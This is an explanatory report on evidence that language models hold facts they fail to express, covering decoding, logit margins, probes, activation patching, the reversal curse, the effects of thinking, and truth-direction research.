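# Right and Wrong Answers in the Same Network: Evidence That Language Models Hold Facts They Fail to Express

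## What it means for a network to hold a right and a wrong answer

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. When a user asks a factual question and the model has no search tool, the answer has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The answer is often false. Sometimes this is because the model never learned the fact, but researchers have also found many cases in which the same model gives the true answer when the question is reworded, or in which a simple classifier recovers the true answer from the numbers the network computes while producing the false one. These cases are the basis for the claim that language models hold facts they fail to express, where expressing a fact means giving it as the actual answer.

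What "hold" means is much less obvious, and it depends on how the network gets from a question to an answer.

### From question to answer

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split is not always intuitive. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the Google model examined in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the vector has 5,376 numbers and the stack has 62 layers.

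A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately; according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, this is often where a model retrieves facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

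state after layer *n* = initial vector + sum of all attention and MLP updates up to layer *n*

The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, though many papers use the term "residual stream". Each layer adds an update to this vector, so the network can carry two answers at once. One update can favour "Canberra" as Australia's capital and another "Sydney", and both can remain in the hidden state through the final layer unless a later layer counteracts one of them.

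At the end, an output map turns the last layer's hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

probability of token *t* = e^(logit of *t*) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The network's computation stops there, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. Since the next token depends on the final hidden state at the last position, everything relevant in the question has to reach that position through attention. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) accordingly distinguishes encoding information in the hidden states from reading it out as an answer, and either can fail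 while the other works.

### Sydney, 12; Canberra, 11

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each city name is one token. "Sydney" gets a logit of 12 and "Canberra" a logit of 11. The logit margin, which is one answer's logit minus its rival's, is 1 in favour of Sydney, so greedy decoding gives Sydney every time. Sampling between the two cities gives Canberra with probability e^11 / (e^12 + e^11), which is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. The chance that twenty draws all give Sydney is about 1 in 500.

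This network contains both answers, and the right one is visible in its output probabilities without a probe. A test that records one greedy answer per question still counts the fact as missing from the model, but that result depends as much on the decoding rule as on the network.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Half of the conclusions were foils, altered by a single edit so that they did not follow. Under greedy decoding the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet the logit margin of YES over NO was generally larger for the valid conclusions than for the foils. The model answered YES even to the foils because the margins as a group lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy to 81%.

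The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the right answer opens with a token of probability 0.4 and continues with probability 0.95, for a total of 0.38. A wrong answer opens with a token of probability 0.5, but its best continuation has probability 0.6, for a total of 0.30. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer's opening token and ends with the less probable answer. This is one reason why Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, distrust any single generated answer as a measure of what a model knows. They reserve the term "hidden knowledge" for a more demanding case than the Canberra one, in which the model's internal states rank right answers over wrong ones better than any score based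 on output probabilities does.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, researchers run questions with right and wrong answers through the model, record the hidden states, and train the classifier to tell which answers are right. They then test it on new questions. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), the language model put a high probability on "yes" when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its hidden states classified "no" as more likely. Most such probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the usual reason, which is that a more complex probe may learn features that the network does not use.

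The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a logit margin can have a high AUC even in a model that answers YES to everything.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output map to the hidden state of an earlier layer and lists the tokens that layer favours. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues read the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20, where "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. A token that ranks first at one layer may rank lower at later ones, and in some models the early readings are unusable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

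Activation patching changes hidden states as well as reading them. Researchers overwrite a hidden state in one run with the saved state from a run on a different input, and observe what happens to the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues run the model once on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and once on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". In a third run they repeat the Colosseum prompt but insert one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to cause the shift in this context. Researchers often measure the shift as a change in the logit margin. A null result is harder to interpret because changing one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places jointly, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows.

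### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model has the right answer" can stand for any of the following:

- The weights hold the fact.
- The answer is decodable from the hidden states during this run.
- That information influences the output of this run.
- The model would give the answer under another prompt.

These claims need different evidence. For the weights, the most practical evidence is behavioural. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the model the Wikipedia passage in which a fact appears, up to just before the answer, and ask it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about the fact. If more than half of the gradable responses are right on either task, they count the fact as "encoded", which this report calls "stored". They count it as known only if the model meets the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions,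 two of which ask for the fact in reverse. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

If a model answers correctly under another prompt, that is good evidence that its weights hold the fact, as long as the prompt does not give the answer away. It is weak evidence about the run that went wrong, because the hidden states may have carried no trace of the right answer then.

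Decodability has the opposite weakness. It concerns the run in question, but probes can decode a great deal that has no bearing on the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to models that process both images and text, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. From the hidden states, probes could also recover the sphere's material and size and the colours of background objects, none of which the question mentioned. A probe that recovers the capital of Australia might likewise have found information that has no bearing on the model's answer. Decodable information can also come from the prompt rather than the weights. Laubrock, for example, uses probes to detect whether a human or an AI wrote a text that the prompt contains in full.

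An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows why a causal test is needed to determine whether the information influences the output. They had Gemma 3 27B judge answers to trivia questions, then replaced the answer tokens in its input with average values. This nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at a single position, the line break just after the answer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the states at two later positions recovered none of it at any layer, although probes could decode the relevant information there too.

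Influence also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture. For example, a patch that cuts Sydney's lead over Canberra from 1 to 0.1 would raise Canberra's chance under sampling from 27% to about 48%, but the greedy answer would still be Sydney.

### Rejecting Sydney is easier than finding Canberra

Much of the evidence from probes concerns judging whether a given answer is correct, which is a different ability from supplying the correct answer. The two are equivalent for a yes-or-no question, since rejecting "yes" leaves only "no". But rejecting one answer to an open question can leave several others. A model that rejects "Sydney" as the capital of Australia still has to choose among Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Canberra.

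Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model that can detect its wrong answers can also correct them. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly at the first attempt. The researchers then showed the model each of its own answers, asked whether it was right, and asked for a second answer. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. It replaced 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the replacements were correct. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted whether the model would accept or reject its answer with an AUC of 0.986, but predicted whether a replacement for a wrong answer would be right with an AUC of only 0.614. The second result is a weak signal, though it is above chance and better than any prediction the researchers could get from the model's stated confidence or output probabilities. They compare this to human memory, where a person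 can fail to recall a name and still recognise that a proposed name is wrong. A probe that detects errors therefore does not prove that the network contains the corrections.

### Where the right answer can drop out

In the simplest case of a wrong answer, the weights never held the fact. It may have been absent from the training text, or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. Changing the prompt cannot then retrieve the fact, though the model may still guess it or infer it from other facts.

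A model can give a wrong answer even though its weights hold the right one, because the prompt fails to retrieve it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, for the word that means managing a country's international relations independently, without seeking input from others. The model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried. When told that the word begins with *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none in another 20 attempts without the letter. The researchers caution that a definition plus a first letter might let a model search for a fitting word instead of retrieving one it had already linked to the definition.

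A retrieved answer can also lose on score, as Canberra does, usually at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of two Llama models on trivia and search-engine questions. In about two-fifths of these errors, a correct opening was among the tokens that made up the top 95% of the probability at the first step, but another token scored higher. This can happen, for example, because later components push a token's score down or because probability is split across phrasings, according to *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on the personal website Oliver's Notes. If three different openings of a correct answer get 20% each and "Sydney" gets 30%, greedy decoding picks Sydney, although the correct openings total 60%.

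Finally, the first token can be right and the rest wrong. Asked for the capital of Papua New Guinea, a model may begin correctly with "Port" but continue with "Vila", the capital of Vanuatu, instead of "Moresby". To measure indirectly how common this might be, Sok and colleagues took errors in which a correct first token had been among the likely candidates and supplied that token themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model then completed 54% of the answers correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter model about 50%. Some of the remaining failures presumably involve facts that the weights never held, so a single wrong answer is rarely enough to tell why the model got it wrong.

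None of these failures implies an intention to mislead. Greedy decoding gives "Sydney" because 12 is larger than 11, and that comparison involves neither the person asking nor what they will come to believe. Some researchers use "deception" for a narrower pattern, in which a probe is confidently right while the model's output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues adopt the term for consistency with earlier work and explicitly make no claim about communicative intentions. In their tests on two older models, such cases were rare on two of three question sets. Showing an intention to mislead would also require evidence that the model produces the false answer because of its effect on the reader.

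## Behavioural tests: facts a model produces in one setting and not in another

If a model answers questions about the same fact correctly in one setting and wrongly in another, the difference between the settings is a clue to what failed. These tests require only the model's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose hidden states they cannot see.

### Ten questions about a Scottish band

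Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions about it are as follows:

- Two give the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. One leaves the sentence for the model to finish, and the other asks for the bassist's name.
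- Two direct questions ask for the bassist without giving the passage, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording.
- Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians, again in two wordings.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

The researchers put every question to 13 models, eight times with thinking and eight times without, which gave about 4.5 million responses. "Thinking" here means text that a model generates before its final answer, either because its training taught it to or because the prompt asks for steps. Another model graded the responses. Each question's grade is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

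grade = correct / (correct + incorrect)

With three correct responses, one incorrect and four that the grader could not place in either group, the grade is 0.75. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. As before, "stored" means a pass on either question with the passage, and "known" means a pass on all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers test storage only without thinking but test knowledge both with and without it, which sorts the facts into five profiles:

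| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

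By these rules, Gemini 3 Pro stores 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 stores 95.3%. But without thinking, 25.8% of all the facts are stored but not known in Gemini 3 Pro, and 33.7% in GPT-5. With thinking, these figures fall to about 11% and 12%. Most of these models' failures are therefore on facts stored in their weights.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share of facts that are stored but not recalled without thinking rises from about 14% to 40%. Part of that rise occurs because the larger model stores more facts that it can then fail to recall. Among stored facts alone, the paper's figures imply that recall without thinking improves from about 6% to 47%, which is still poor.

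### A lenient rule and a strict one

The gap between stored and known facts depends heavily on how the two are defined: a fact counts as "stored" if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as "known" only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts and four out of four for only 66%, which is close to the real results, even though every question in this example is equally hard. Real passes are not independent, so this does not fully explain the gap, but it does mean that the third of facts counted as not recalled are not necessarily all out of reach.

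The results for GPT-5 support this. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stores and both reverse questions for 74%. It passes all four for about 65%, which implies that it can answer without the passage in at least one direction for about 92%.

The wording of the questions seems to matter little. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia's wording with everyday wording and found no significant difference, though comparing overall success rates could miss wordings that help with some facts and hurt equally with others. The 0.5 cut-off isn't decisive either, since storage stays near its ceiling in the strongest models even at 0.99.

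A more serious worry is that the passages, which average 116 words, may give a model enough context to guess a fact it has never learned. To prevent this, the researchers had a model select facts whose answers were hard to guess. For example, the selection prompt rules out "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. But the same prompt includes "tennis player" as a good completion for a sentence calling Liam Broady a British professional, even though the limited number of professional sports makes that answer easier to guess. Later checks may have removed such cases.

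Gemma 3 1B gives a rough idea of how much guessing could matter. It stores 14.3% of the facts by the lenient rule and knows 1.0%. Some of that 14.3% may be guesses, and a stronger model could guess better because it has learned more about the people and places in the passage. Testing models on passages about events after their training would measure guessing directly. Guessing does not plausibly explain the answer "Bobby Paterson", but the figure of 95–98% probably includes some answers that the models inferred. That figure also applies only to facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which are likely to be well represented in training text.

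### Rare facts

Language models do worse on rare facts than on popular ones, and researchers have usually attributed this to the weights lacking the capacity to store the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues tested this by comparing facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their dataset. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

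Multiplying the storage and recall rates shows that the model both stores and recalls about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would rise only to 63%, so nearly all of the difference in this model comes from recall. The older explanation still fits small models, where the storage gap is much larger. Page views only approximate how often a fact appears in the training text, which the researchers could not see.

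A rare fact may appear in only a few contexts, so an ordinary question is less likely to resemble any of them. Giving the model the passage restores one of those contexts. This would explain why the model can complete the sentence but not answer the question, although the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

### The reversal curse

The order in which training text presents the parts of a fact also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either always with the name first or always with the description first. When a question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time for description-first facts and 50.0% for name-first facts. When the question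 reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0% respectively.

The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, whereas Canberra was a close second to Sydney. But models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is in using facts from the weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

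These failures could mean that the weights hold the link from name to description but no link back, or that they hold both links and recall fails in one direction. Calderon and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that if the link back were missing, reverse questions should be harder than direct ones whether a model produces the answer itself or chooses it from a list. In their tests, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from four options, nine models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

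This inference has a gap, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options. The reverse question about Paterson's band offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can choose correctly without a link from Paterson to Love and Money. It can start from "Love and Money", recall the band's bassist in the trained direction, and see that he matches. It can also reject "Friends Again", because it appears in the question as a different band.

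An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, suggests that models do work this way. They fine-tuned six chat models on invented facts written in a single order, either name first or description first. They then tested whether the models could produce the name from the description and whether they could pick it from four options. Models trained on name-first facts almost never produced the name (0.3% to 3.9%) but picked it 65% to 78% of the time, which agrees with Calderon and colleagues. The pattern reversed for models trained on description-first facts, which produced the name 85% to 94% of the time but picked it only 22% to 31% of the time, close to chance.

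Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a tendency to start recall from names. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name, even when names appeared only in the options. This works if training put the name first, but if training put the description first, the model fails to recall the description from the name and may invent a match. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the piece, and picked Pendleton.

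Recognising an answer is therefore not always easier than recalling it. Success on reverse multiple-choice questions is good evidence that the weights hold the fact in some form, but a model could succeed with a link in only one direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed facts. This fits the view that ordinary training leaves out the reverse link, though the backward training could also have made an existing link easier to use.

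### What thinking adds

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it. This is surprising because the answer to a WikiProfile question, such as where Oasis played their first gig, is a single fact that requires no chain of deductions.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps: it might make answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often, it might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall the fact itself. More variety would produce more occasional successes but not more consistent ones, and the models trained to think became more consistent. The Gemma 3 models, which thought only because they were prompted to, did fit the variety explanation. They were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right and less likely to get nearly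 all of them right.

Inference is harder to separate from recall. Thinking let models produce fewer than 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that it mostly helps with facts already in the weights. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The comparison group is also small, with about 40 facts for Gemini 3 Pro.

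In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models that can answer with thinking on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. The advantage from thinking often grew as *k* increased, and in one case thinking nearly doubled pass@k. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk. A later section covers right answers that never appear even in 1,000 attempts.

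The researchers found evidence for two mechanisms, the first of which is extra computation. Each extra token adds a pass through the network's layers, so even meaningless text gives the network more steps before it answers. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not explain the whole gain.

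For instance, the model without thinking gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year, 2018, after the long filler but not after the short one. On the first question set, the benefit of filler peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The second mechanism is that seeing related facts helps the model recall the right one. The researchers took the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any statements that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. This worked considerably better than giving it meaningless text of similar length. With thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, and named the seventh king when given filler instead. The fact probably also appears in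 ordered lists of kings in the training text, so thinking may help for the same reason as the Wikipedia passage, except that the model has to write the passage itself.

How much each mechanism contributes depends on the measure. In another of the paper's analyses, ordinary thinking averages 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. If those figures are comparable with the ones above, filler alone produces most of the gain on a single attempt. The researchers attribute most of the gain to related facts, but they base this on results from many attempts per question, where filler never fully matches real thinking.

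A model can also recall false facts while thinking. On the first set, the final answer was right 26.4% of the time when the thinking contained at least one false fact, against 41.4% when all the facts were true. On the second set, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. This remaining gap is still a correlation, since they did not insert false facts to test their effect.

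Thinking also helps most where direct recall is weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. One possible reason is that the thinking often lists candidate answers, according to Gekhman and colleagues. A model that has listed several bands can check each one in the trained direction, just as it can with multiple-choice options. In that case, thinking would get around the reversal curse even if the model stored no link from Paterson to his band.

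Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They conclude that the models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

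Activation patching can test whether a single hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning is enough to bring out an answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B school-level arithmetic problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. They then copied a hidden state from the reasoning run into the last position of the direct-answer run, at the same layer, and let the model continue generating.

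Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led the direct run to the right answer, including nearly all of those that Llama had got wrong with written reasoning. But a typical problem allows thousands of patches, one for each combination of token and layer, and a single success was enough for the problem to count. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the copied states in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of these patches still gave the right answer. With that many attempts per problem, random vectors might also have solved a large share of the problems at least once.

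It is also doubtful that the copied states contained finished answers. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% in Llama), and patches from verbs worked about twice as often as patches from calculated results. If the states had contained finished answers, patches from late in the reasoning, near the results of calculations, should have worked best. Many successful patches led the model to write out its own reasoning, so these patches may have done little more than prompt it to start solving the problem.

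In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. On average, 17% of the single patches gave the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in that direction, without changing its length. This raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached with full reasoning. The models wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 200 or more.

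These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the direct run could have reached the right answer, because the researchers used the correct answer to sort the states. On a true-or-false question, some patches lead to "true" and others to "false". If "true" is correct, averaging the states that led to it may produce a direction that favours "true" whether or not the model held any information about the answer. Twenty-two of the 25 tasks have a short list of possible answers, so this objection applies to most of the results.

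This objection is weaker for the three tasks with numerical answers, because a general push towards "true" or "B" cannot produce a particular number. On the school-level problems, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote out short calculations on the way to its answers. However, the direction still came from a full reasoning run on the same question.

The experiment shows that changing one hidden state can be enough to turn a wrong direct answer into a right one, but not that the direct run already carried the information. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, about where it was without any change. Training a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone brought no improvement either. Most of the tasks test reasoning, so it is unclear whether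 the same change would bring out a stored fact that a model fails to recall.

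## Probes that tell right answers from wrong ones

Unlike behavioural tests, probes can examine the run in which a model gives a wrong answer. The first probes had the easier task of sorting ready-made sentences into true and false.

### The atomic number of hydrogen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most were made from tables, with true statements using the value from the correct row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones using a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the statements through two open models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network to classify statements from five topics as true or false based on the models' hidden states. They then tested it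 on the sixth topic.

At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% with the internal states of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences probably contained few clues to which were true.

Azaria and Mitchell had reason to expect this result, because keeping track of truth could help a model predict text. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a one-layer toy network can learn to track truth when its training data groups true statements together and false statements together. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false in a way that a linear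 probe can detect.

The classifier did worse on sentences that a model had written itself. On 245 statements from OPT, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier called about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were. With a higher cut-off for calling a statement true, accuracy at the best layer rose to 71%.

### A statement and its negation

Training a probe in this way requires someone to label the statements, which limits it to questions people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

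1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record a hidden state for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each state into a probability that the text is true, called p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

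Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 1.45. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the probe splits the questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of "yes" and "no" gave the higher accuracy, a step that uses labels.

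Across five models and ten question sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether the models would imitate the errors. Most did not, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a prompt can change a model's answer while the right one can still be decoded.

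The weakness of CCS is that a probe can satisfy the formula without tracking truth, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the letter *z*. Such a probe would give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question has a *z*, and the reverse when it does not. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is never undecided, so its loss is zero.

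The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They prompted Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. That feature may have been the right answer in the original tests, but CCS is not guaranteed to find the right answer.

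### Paris is not in France

Labels prevent a probe from learning "Banana", but it may still learn something that usually accompanies truth, such as probability, since true sentences tend to be likelier than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements in which the true ones are not generally the likelier ones. Given "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B ranked "France" above every other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.63 among negated statements about cities, compared with +0.85 among ordinary ones.

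Marks and Tegmark then plotted the hidden states along the directions in which they varied most. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. The direction from false to true often matched between sets of statements, but not always. For example, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

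Marks and Tegmark also suggest that when there is no such abstract signal, a probe might detect how closely two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe for association would do very well on ordinary statements and get negated ones backwards. They note that Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences with "not".

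Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. The probe worked on both forms from the middle layers onwards. A near-perfect score on one kind of sentence is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a representation of truth, although the later layers seem to contain something closer to one.

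### When the probe and the output disagree

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output for several reasons, and not all of them involve a fact that the model fails to express. Liu and colleagues compared the two on three question sets, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the results were as follows:

| Question set | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
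| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

"Deception", as defined earlier, was common only on CREAK. Most of the remaining mismatches fit two other patterns the researchers define. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. The probe may score slightly better because its probabilities match its accuracy more closely, but it has hardly recovered the right answer. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output do well on different questions.

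The gain from combining the probe and the output on SciQ supports the second explanation. If the output were just a degraded version of what the probe reads, adding it to the probe should not help. Liu and colleagues conclude that most mismatches arise because the probe and the output rely on different pathways to a prediction.

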